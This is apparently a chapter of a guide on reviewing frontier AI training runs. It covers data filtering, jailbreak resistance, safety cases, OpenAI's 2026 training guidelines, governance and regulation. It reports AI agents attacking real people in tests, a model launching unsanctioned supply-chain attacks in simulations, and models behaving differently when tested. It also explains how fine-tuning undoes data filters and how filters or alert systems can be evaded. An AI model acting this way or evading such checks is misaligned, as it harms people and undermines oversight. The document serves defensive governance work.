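Deployment safeguards aren't due until somebody uses the model, so a reviewer can't inspect the finished versions before training. The reviewer can still check which safeguards the company has already built, who will build the rest, and whether any depend on how the training run is set up. Removing dangerous text from the pretraining data, for example, has to be decided before the run, because a company that changes its mind afterward has to train the model again.

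### What the team can build on the predecessor

Much of the protection around a model comes from software and people separate from the model itself. Input filters check what users ask, output filters check the answers, account checks establish who the users are, and monitoring staff investigate suspicious activity. The team can put all of these safeguards around the predecessor model, attack them, and fix the weak points before the new model exists.

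The predecessor also has real users, who behave differently from invented ones. Anthropic saw this with a classifier it built to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Real conversations often fell into grey areas that its synthetic test data had missed. Some of the flagged conversations were about current events, and a second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

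The company can also use such measurements to work out how many people it must hire. Suppose the example model will handle 50 million conversations a day and the filter flags 0.1% of them, or 50,000. If one person can check 200 a day, the company needs 250 people at work every day to check them all. If a reviewing tool correctly clears 90% of the flags, the company needs 25 people.

The response plan should cover a complete shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The security company F5 (2026) reports that the government later reversed the order.

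Refusal training has to wait for the finished model because it changes that model's weights. The final attack tests also have to wait, but the environment for those tests can be ready earlier. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A developer that relies on an outside tester should ask whether the tester can safely handle the planned model.

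| Safeguard | What the reviewer can ask for before training | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | A working version that outsiders have attacked on the predecessor | Adjustment to the new model's answers |
| Account checks and monitoring | Working checks, measured flag rates and a hiring plan | Flag rates for the new model |
| Response plan | A rehearsal that includes switching the model off | Nothing |
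| Refusal training | Training examples and a named team | The training itself |
| Final attack tests | A secure test environment, booked attackers and a pass mark | The tests |
| Pretraining data filter | The finished filter and results from small models | Nothing |

### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusals and output filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without the filters. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge.

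In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of data filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-relevant biology. About 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. A small classifier could then pick out the harmless ones, but the team removed all of the flagged documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, which used 50 billion tokens, adding the classifier to one version of the filter reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to about 5%.

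The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training, and the whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 chips. If the cost grows in proportion to the amount of text, filtering the example run's 5×10^13 tokens would cost about $520,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or roughly 0.1% of the price of the run. A frontier developer would probably want a larger classifier, but the computing cost is a poor reason to skip the filter.

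The filtered models scored about as well as chance on biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They showed no clear loss of other abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, while attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps.

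Chen, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They compared six ways of detecting such text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, was the most accurate on sample documents but too expensive to run on the entire collection, so they used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the combined filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the test of harmful knowledge, possibly because the sample documents were AI-written and too different from real web pages. A reviewer should therefore ask for results from small models trained on the filtered data, not just the filter's accuracy on samples.

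Anthropic's best filter lowered the model's score on the test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. It found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities. But even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

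Experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggest that filtering training data has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the concern that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

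But the example model has 10^12 weights, hundreds of times more than any of these. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. It also notes that developers often don't publish how much data they removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, but leaves harm-specific detectors for future training.

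### What filtering fails to stop

Someone with the right data can restore filtered-out knowledge by fine-tuning the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the fine-tuning in "Deep Ignorance" would cost less than $100 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This hurt larger models' performance on viruses more, but even the largest recovered after $47 to $79 worth of fine-tuning.

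These attacks used about 0.06% of the original training compute in "Deep Ignorance" and up to 0.4% for the largest protein model. The same shares of the example run would cost between $230,000 and $1.8 million, which would stop an amateur but not a state. Dangerous data may be harder to get than chips. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology papers and related tests they used came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made recovery harder in *DETER* by also training the model to predict the unwanted text badly. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

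A user can also supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models in "Deep Ignorance" did well on biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented the models from using such passages. No combination of safeguards the researchers tried held up against fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

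The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image model trained only on real pictures that a safety filter had passed still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Later fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe images even when all the new pictures were safe. Filtering is also difficult for hacking because defenders need most of the same skills as attackers.

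Biologists may want a model that knows virology. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with small removable parts, each of which learned one sensitive subject. A company could give vetted laboratories the virology part and switch it off for everyone else. Switching a part off worked about as well as filtering, and the gap between models with and without the knowledge widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The company must still choose the subjects before training, and someone who steals the complete weights gets every part.

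For the example run, the reviewers should lean towards filtering too much. If the filter removes useful virology papers, the company can add that knowledge later for perhaps $1.8 million, on the estimate above, but if it leaves dangerous papers in, the company would have to spend the $417 million again to get a model that wasn't trained on them.

### Whether a safeguard will hold on a stronger model

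Good results on the predecessor are weak evidence about the next model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but over 7 hours for a model released six months later. The Institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection. Across models, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

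A stronger model can even be easier to attack. If it understands a rare language or a code that the filter doesn't, the attacker and the model can communicate without the filter detecting it.

Behaviour can also get worse from one model to the next. In simulated hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers had switched off its hacking filters to see what it would attempt. A developer that had based Astra's safeguards on its predecessors' behaviour would have underestimated how often it would attempt such attacks.

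The reviewer can roughly estimate the filter's miss rate on the new model from the trend across earlier models. Suppose one filter missed 1% of dangerous answers from the model before the predecessor and 2% from the predecessor, and the example run is an equally large step. Extending the trend in logits gives about 4%. The answers would also be correct more often, because the score on the dangerous-capability test is forecast to rise from 40% to 70%. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 20 of the predecessor's answers would get past the filter, 8 of them correct. With the new model, 40 would get past, 28 of them correct. Even if the filter still missed only 2%, the number of correct answers getting past it would rise from 8 to 14.

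Two past models are weak evidence of a trend, so the team should also simulate the expected gap between the new model and its filter. It can guard the predecessor with an older, weaker filter and see which attacks begin to work. Experts can also write answers like those they expect from the new model, disguise them in codes or rare languages, and run them through the current filter. If the filter fails, the team can improve it during the months of training, but the final tests are necessary even if it passes.

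The company's work on safeguards is probably a better guide to whether they will be ready than the previous model's score. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The paper also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use, so a reviewer can ask before training why any of them are missing. A high ranking shouldn't be enough to pass the review, because even $14,000 is little money for an organised group.

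### Conditions on later use

An approval can let training start while restricting what happens to the model afterwards. Each restriction needs a test for lifting it, with a pass mark set before anyone knows the result.

| Condition for the example run | What lifts it |
|---|---|
| Only a test team of 20 may use the finished model | No unauthorised action in 1,000 varied simulated tasks |
| At release, only 500 vetted organisations get access | Outside experts spend 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak |
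| The company may not publish the weights | A new review, with evidence about what outsiders could turn the model into |

If the model passes all 1,000 tasks, the true rate of unauthorised actions on such tasks is probably below 0.3%. If staff give it a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 3,000 incidents a day, so monitoring has to continue after the condition is lifted.

Limited access gives the company time to find problems while it can still contain them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged release that starts with few users and expands as monitoring builds confidence. OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

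The ban on publishing weights should be the hardest to lift. Once the weights are public, the company can't fix a jailbreak, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Of the safeguards discussed here, only the data filter's effects and the model's refusals stay with the weights, and the refusals are easy to remove.

### What can wait until training ends

A developer might reasonably object that most of this work belongs after training, when the team will know what the model can do and can test against the latest attacks instead of last year's. If the model turns out to be harmless, waiting will also have spared the company unnecessary work.

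Refusal training and the final tests can be finished after the training run, but the rules for internal access need to be ready by the time it ends. Otherwise, hundreds of employees may have the model before anyone has tested it properly, and taking it away will be harder than withholding it would have been.

The company will also be in a hurry to sell. Suppose the finished model would earn $30 million a week and the filters and monitoring need twelve weeks of work. Starting that work after training would cost the company $360 million in delayed sales, and whoever insists on finishing it will have to justify that cost to the rest of the company. Doing the work during training avoids the delay. Anthropic gained this advantage by preparing its ASL-3 protections early.

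Some choices can't wait until training ends. By then, the company has chosen its data and any removable parts of the model, and it may have promised customers that it will publish the weights. If the reviewers have time to settle only one safeguard before the run starts, it should be the data filter, since the team can still build the others during training.

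## The written case and who can refuse

When the small-scale tests finish, several teams each hold part of the evidence about the planned run. Forecasters have their curves, the security team has a list of missing controls, and another team has tried the filters on the previous model. Somebody has to collect this evidence in one file so that everyone who decides on the run judges the same plan and an auditor can later check what they approved.

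### What goes into the file

| Part of the file | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Purpose and size | A general-purpose successor to the current model. Pretraining takes 3×10^26 FLOP, or 121 days on 72,000 chips, followed by up to 3×10^25 FLOP of RL on named kinds of task. |
| Forecast | A score of 70% on the dangerous-capability test, against a threshold of 75%, with a 31% chance of crossing. With better tools, the score is 79% and the chance 69%. |
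| Protections and dates | The data filter is ready before launch, the new security by day 27, the rules for internal access by day 121, and the output filters and monitoring before release. |
| Known gaps | Nobody has forecast how the model will tend to behave, or tested the filters on a model this strong. |
| Events that reopen the decision | The new security is late, a checkpoint scores above its forecast range, the team wants a new kind of RL task, or somebody finds a flaw in a protection that the approval relied on. |

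The purpose matters because a smaller run might achieve it. If the company mainly wants a cheaper product, the smaller run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP considered earlier could be enough.

The forecast should appear with its assumptions, because an executive who sees only the 31% can't tell how much that figure depends on the allowance for better tools.

Every plan for an untrained model has gaps, so an empty list of known gaps should worry reviewers more than a long one. Each event that would reopen the decision needs a named person to watch for it, preferably someone outside the training team, because engineers in the third month of a run are unlikely to reread the approval file to see whether it still applies.

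### How a safety case is built

A file like this records what the company knows and plans, and a safety case adds the reasoning for why the run is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim to prove, such as a limit on the risk. Arguments explain why the claim holds, evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case applies. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

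The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents, when critics argued that a company could follow every design rule without assessing its system as a whole. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its frontier safety policy. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to justify the policy as well as show that the developer followed it. For the example run, the developer would have to explain why a model that scores just below 75% is safe enough to hold under ordinary security.

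Buhl and colleagues mainly discuss deployment, though they mention the decision to begin a training run as another use. Their own sketch relies on an "inability argument", which holds that a model can't cause serious harm even if it tries. That won't work for the example run, which may well cross the threshold. Its developer has to argue from the protections instead. A short case covering only theft might look like this:

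**Claim:** In the year after launch, the chance that somebody steals the model and uses it in a mass-casualty attack is at most 0.1%, which is the most the company will accept.

**Scope:** The run stays within its planned compute and RL allowance, and the company doesn't publish the weights.

**Arguments and evidence:**

1. Up to 6.7×10^25 FLOP, a checkpoint has at most a 5% chance of being over the threshold. The evidence is the predecessor's score and the curve fitted to smaller runs.
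2. Training stops at that point unless the new security has passed its test. The evidence is a rehearsal in which the software stopped a small run at a set limit.
3. Under the new security, the chance of theft is at most 2% a year. The evidence is a set of failed break-in attempts by hired attackers, plus expert estimates.
4. The finished model has at most a 69% chance of being over the threshold. The evidence is the forecast, including the allowance for better tools.
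5. A thief with such a model has a 5% chance of carrying out a successful attack. The evidence is a survey of experts.

Multiplying the last three figures gives 2% × 69% × 5%, or about 0.07% a year. The 27 days before the new security is ready add less than 0.002%, even if the chance of theft during that time is 8% a year. The total is within the tolerance.

Written out like this, the case is easy to attack. If the true chance of theft is 3% instead of 2%, the total comes to just over 0.1% and the claim fails. Ten failed break-in attempts are too few to distinguish 2% from 3%, so the third argument depends almost entirely on expert judgement. A reviewer could also accept every step but reject the objective. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an illustrative figure, treating a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. The example company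 tolerates a risk 10,000 times as high.

The scope has to allow for changes after approval. Buhl and colleagues include a buffer that covers a year of improvements in prompting and tools, plus extra training with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For the example run, a tenth is 3×10^25 FLOP, which happens to equal its RL allowance. Once the developer uses up the buffer, it has to write a new case.

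### What safety engineers dislike about AI safety cases

AI researchers borrowed the safety case from industries that build aircraft and reactors. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, think the researchers left out much of what makes it useful. Most published AI safety cases focus on deployment, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. The same reasoning favours writing the case before training, while the developer can still change the data or the method.

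Feakins and colleagues would also dislike the separate safety case for pretraining that other researchers have proposed, because early and late training decisions affect each other. They are right about this, since a base model that is harmless by itself can become dangerous after RL. But a developer can't write a complete case about RL tasks it hasn't designed. It could instead start one document at budget approval and extend it at every later stage, keeping the old versions so that reviewers can see which assumptions changed.

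Some AI safety cases present evidence for a claim without arguing that the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one such template, which puts test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The example run's case would have the same fault if it cited ten failed break-ins as proof that theft was unlikely. It would also need an argument that the hired attackers resemble real ones and that the tests covered every place the weights are stored.

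Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. This is probably the greatest danger for a pre-training review, because the people writing the case usually want the run to go ahead. Greenblatt, a critic they discuss, thinks safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

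According to Buhl and colleagues, most practitioners in other industries consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are. Such evidence is hard to collect because accidents are rare. Even without that evidence, the example shows one modest benefit of a safety case, which is that a critic can point to the 2% and ask where it came from.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

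OpenAI had paused training of its latest models over unexpected behaviour by AI agents when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. According to the fullest press account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, this applies to starting a run as well as continuing one.

The documentation covers three kinds of technical safeguard. Training should discourage bad behaviour, so the team checks its data, tasks and graders for faults that would reward cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Containment should limit what the model can reach, and the company keeps attacking its own barriers to find weaknesses. Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for answering urgent alerts. The company keeps tamper-proof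 records of what its AI agents did.

When the training team has finished its case, someone on another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

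The senior leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take both into account. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the case, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

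A badly behaved model can affect other models if the company has used it to write their training data or grade their work. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the company should be able to trace all such uses so that it can remove the effects. After a serious incident, researchers rerun or change parts of the training to find the cause. Staff can ask to see the original records, and the company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible. It publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

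Most of these measures were still recommendations when OpenAI published them. The company wrote that safety documentation "should be required", called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules. 卜 describes many of the measures as requirements, while IT之家 mostly uses "should". Both report that OpenAI had begun adopting the measures and expected them to change.

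| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required by 18 August 2026 |
| Staff pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false | Expected of staff by 18 August 2026 |
| Alignment tests before wider internal use of Astra | Mandatory, but after training |
| Safety documentation before an RL run continues | Recommended on 28 September 2026, with work on it under way |
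| Dissenting report, vetoes, accountability in performance reviews and access for oversight bodies | Recommended on 28 September 2026, with work on them under way |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Recommended on 28 September 2026, with work on it under way |

In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI lists sandboxed environments as the safeguard during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI describes the alignment tests for Astra as a gate before broader internal deployment, so they come too late to be used in deciding whether a training run should start.

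A company needs both the August and September rules for alerts because they address different failures. In August, OpenAI relied on staff to pause a run when they couldn't explain an alert, which fails if nobody is paying attention. September's automatic pause solves that problem, but somebody can prevent the pause by acknowledging the alert and then doing nothing.

The call for documentation covers only RL runs. That made sense for OpenAI because its recent trouble came from models acting through tools, but pretraining also produces weights worth stealing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets American and European rules, doesn't fill this gap, because its process for assessing and reducing severe risks applies to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally.

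### What a dissenting report adds

A dissenting report is a sensible remedy for paper safety if its author has time, access to the data and no stake in the run. For the example run, the author might argue that the chance of theft is 4% a year, which would raise the total risk to 0.14%. The training team would then have to find better evidence, add a control or ask for a smaller run. If the training team chooses the author, or gives them two days with a 200-page file, the report probably won't affect the plan.

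Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", a separate argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's version seems easier to defend because the dissenter responds to the team's own argument, so the two sides can't just present separate evidence, and because the team has to answer in writing.

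### Who makes the decision

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. This is quick, and everyone knows who made the decision. But an executive who can overrule the safety advice is usually also responsible for revenue, investors and the next product.

If each reviewer has a veto, one person who notices a fatal problem can stop the run. The engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 had no veto, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

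Vetoes also stop safe runs. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous plan and a 10% chance of refusing a safe one.

| Rule | Dangerous plans stopped | Safe plans refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Two of three must refuse | 65% | 3% |
| Any one of three can refuse | 94% | 27% |

The veto is the best rule if approving a dangerous plan is much worse than delaying a safe one. But real reviewers aren't independent. They read the same file, talk to the same forecasters and may share the same mistaken assumption, so three vetoes provide less protection than the table suggests. Two of OpenAI's three named reviewers also come from research, which has the most to gain from a new model.

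If the head of safety can veto a training run, a chief executive who expects trouble from a sharp and stubborn candidate may appoint somebody more agreeable. The company could then be worse off than with a perceptive adviser who has no veto and must persuade people. Reviewers also need protection from retaliation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, worry that their dismissal from OpenAI in autumn 2026 has left former colleagues afraid to speak.

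A risk officer outside research can follow the company's total risk across all its runs, which reviewers of individual runs may miss. The officer's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on launching models. But the officer relies on researchers for most of the technical information, and so needs staff who can check a forecast.

The board can overrule the chief executive, so it is the natural place for the largest decisions. But directors meet only a few times a year, and most of them can't judge whether a slope of 1.0 logits is plausible. If they approve every frontier run from a short summary written by management, their approval adds little. They are better placed to set the risk tolerance and to decide any case where management wants to exceed it.

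### Owning, challenging and auditing a risk

Banks and other regulated companies often separate the people who own a risk from those who challenge it and those who audit both. The owner wants the activity to go ahead and is accountable for its consequences. The challenger questions the owner's estimates and may have the power to refuse approval. The auditor checks whether both followed the rules, and reports to the board.

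For the example run, the vice-president of research is responsible for the risk of theft and has to get the new security finished. The risk officer challenges the 2% estimate. The auditor checks the training logs to see whether the run stopped at 6.7×10^25 FLOP when the security was late. The auditor shouldn't help decide whether to launch, because nobody can impartially audit a decision they helped to make.

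OpenAI's guidelines roughly fit this pattern. Research leaders own the risk, the dissenting author and the head of safety challenge them, and auditors check the case. Linking ownership to performance reviews could backfire if leaders lose pay for every reported incident, since they would have a reason to report fewer. Rewarding prompt reporting and an accurate safety case would be safer.

Companies' published policies seldom describe such roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 policies against 65 criteria in December 2025. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, which earned it 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues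 also found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

These scores measure what the companies wrote down. A company might have a strong risk officer its policy never mentions, or describe one who has little influence. Even so, an outsider can't hold a company to an arrangement it hasn't published. The study also predates OpenAI's September guidelines.

Governance should be one of the easier parts of these policies to improve. Appointing a risk officer or an auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, unlike forecasting how a new model will behave. The median company scored 20% across the governance criteria, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75%. That gap of 55 percentage points was the largest in the study.

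A reasonable arrangement for the example run would give vetoes to the head of safety and a risk officer outside research. The chief executive could overrule them only with the board's approval, after the directors had read the safety case, the dissenting report and a written reason for going ahead. Without this limit, the chief executive could treat a veto as a recommendation.

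## Approval and notification outside the company

In the example so far, everyone who can refuse the training run works for the company that wants it. Governments can involve outsiders through four duties that people often confuse in public debate. A company may have to tell a government about a planned run, send it a risk assessment, let outsiders check that assessment, or get permission to start.

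| Duty | What it would mean for the example run | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company reports the launch date, 3×10^26 FLOP and 121 days of training. | Nobody, unless another law gives the government that power |
| Risk assessment | The company also sends its forecast, security dates and known gaps. | Nobody, for the same reason |
| Outside review | An auditor reads the file, inspects the data centre and writes an opinion. | The company, if it accepts the auditor's objections |
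| Permission | A regulator approves or refuses the run. | The regulator |

In early December 2026, only the European Union clearly requires any of these before training, and it requires only notification.

### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers usually know before training starts, because they reserve chips long in advance, and under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines they should estimate the compute before the main pretraining run. The example run would pass the threshold after about four days, but its developer knew the planned size when it approved the budget a year earlier. On a natural reading, the notice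 was therefore due within two weeks of that approval.

The company doesn't have to wait for an answer, and it can argue that its model, despite the model's size, poses no systemic risk. The Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally in California.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must finish a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give its AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must include an estimate, which can be a range of dates, of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Signatories also promise to go ahead with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Since development includes training, this comes close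 to requiring a pre-training review. However, the company makes the judgement itself, and its detailed report on a particular model isn't due until release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for later reinforcement learning. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a frontier safety policy, follow it, and explain how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They don't have to announce training runs. Their policies must provide for a review of risks and protections before release or extensive internal use, but don't have to require one before training.

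*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because AI changes so fast, regulating early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives officials some power to check it. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

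If a company promises in its published policy to hold a review before training, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The 72,000 chips in the example run cost about that much in seven hours, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade a company to delay the run. The company could also change its policy, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require companies to get approval before training a model. The legislature's original version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law closely follows California's. *Trust but Verify* reports that Illinois has a similar framework.

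These laws affect what companies check. For models used only internally, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses only risks from models getting around human oversight, so it doesn't cover the theft of an unreleased checkpoint.

### Two American rules that applied before training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to describe how they would protect the training process and the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter, covering plans for the next six months. On that schedule, officials would have learned of the example run between three and six months before launch, too late to complete a nine-month security project.

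President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed reasonable security, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's attorney general. The example company, with one security control due on day 27, would have had to argue that its protections were already reasonable on day 1. No official would have ruled on this in advance, but the attorney general could have sued later.

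Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but a weak reason to drop the security requirement for the large models above it. SB 53, which the same state senator wrote a year later, has no equivalent list of duties before training.

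| Rule | Notification before training | Risk assessment sent before training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | No | In force |
| EU code of practice | Adds a copy of the company's framework | No, only the general framework | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | No | No | In force |
| RAISE Act | No | No | In force from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | No, but details of security | Revoked in January 2025 |
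| SB 1047 | Indirectly, through the safety protocol | Partly, through the same protocol | Vetoed in September 2024 |

None of the six required an outside review before training or permission to start.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals mostly concern what happens after training.

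The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as a single national standard, meant to avoid differing state laws, with independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

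Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence to release an advanced model, but not to train one. In September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring it. Such monitors could watch a training run as it happened.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that could directly limit a training run. Its sponsors announced the plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Under the Act, government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced AI, could require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities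 grow or on what goes into developing them.

Compute is one such input. If CAISI limited each new model to four times its predecessor's training compute, the example run would have to shrink from 3×10^26 to 2×10^26 FLOP, and its forecast score would fall from 70% to 66%. A limit on growth in capability would be harder to apply before training, because CAISI would have to judge the company's forecast.

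| Bill | Before training | Before use or release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No licence for training | Independent organisations check models, and the government can block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act | No licence for training | The company needs approval to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI could limit compute, other inputs or growth in capability | Government staff test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

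Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous activity almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a company approved the example run's budget the day the bill became law and launched the run a full year later, it would still finish training about two months before those measures applied.

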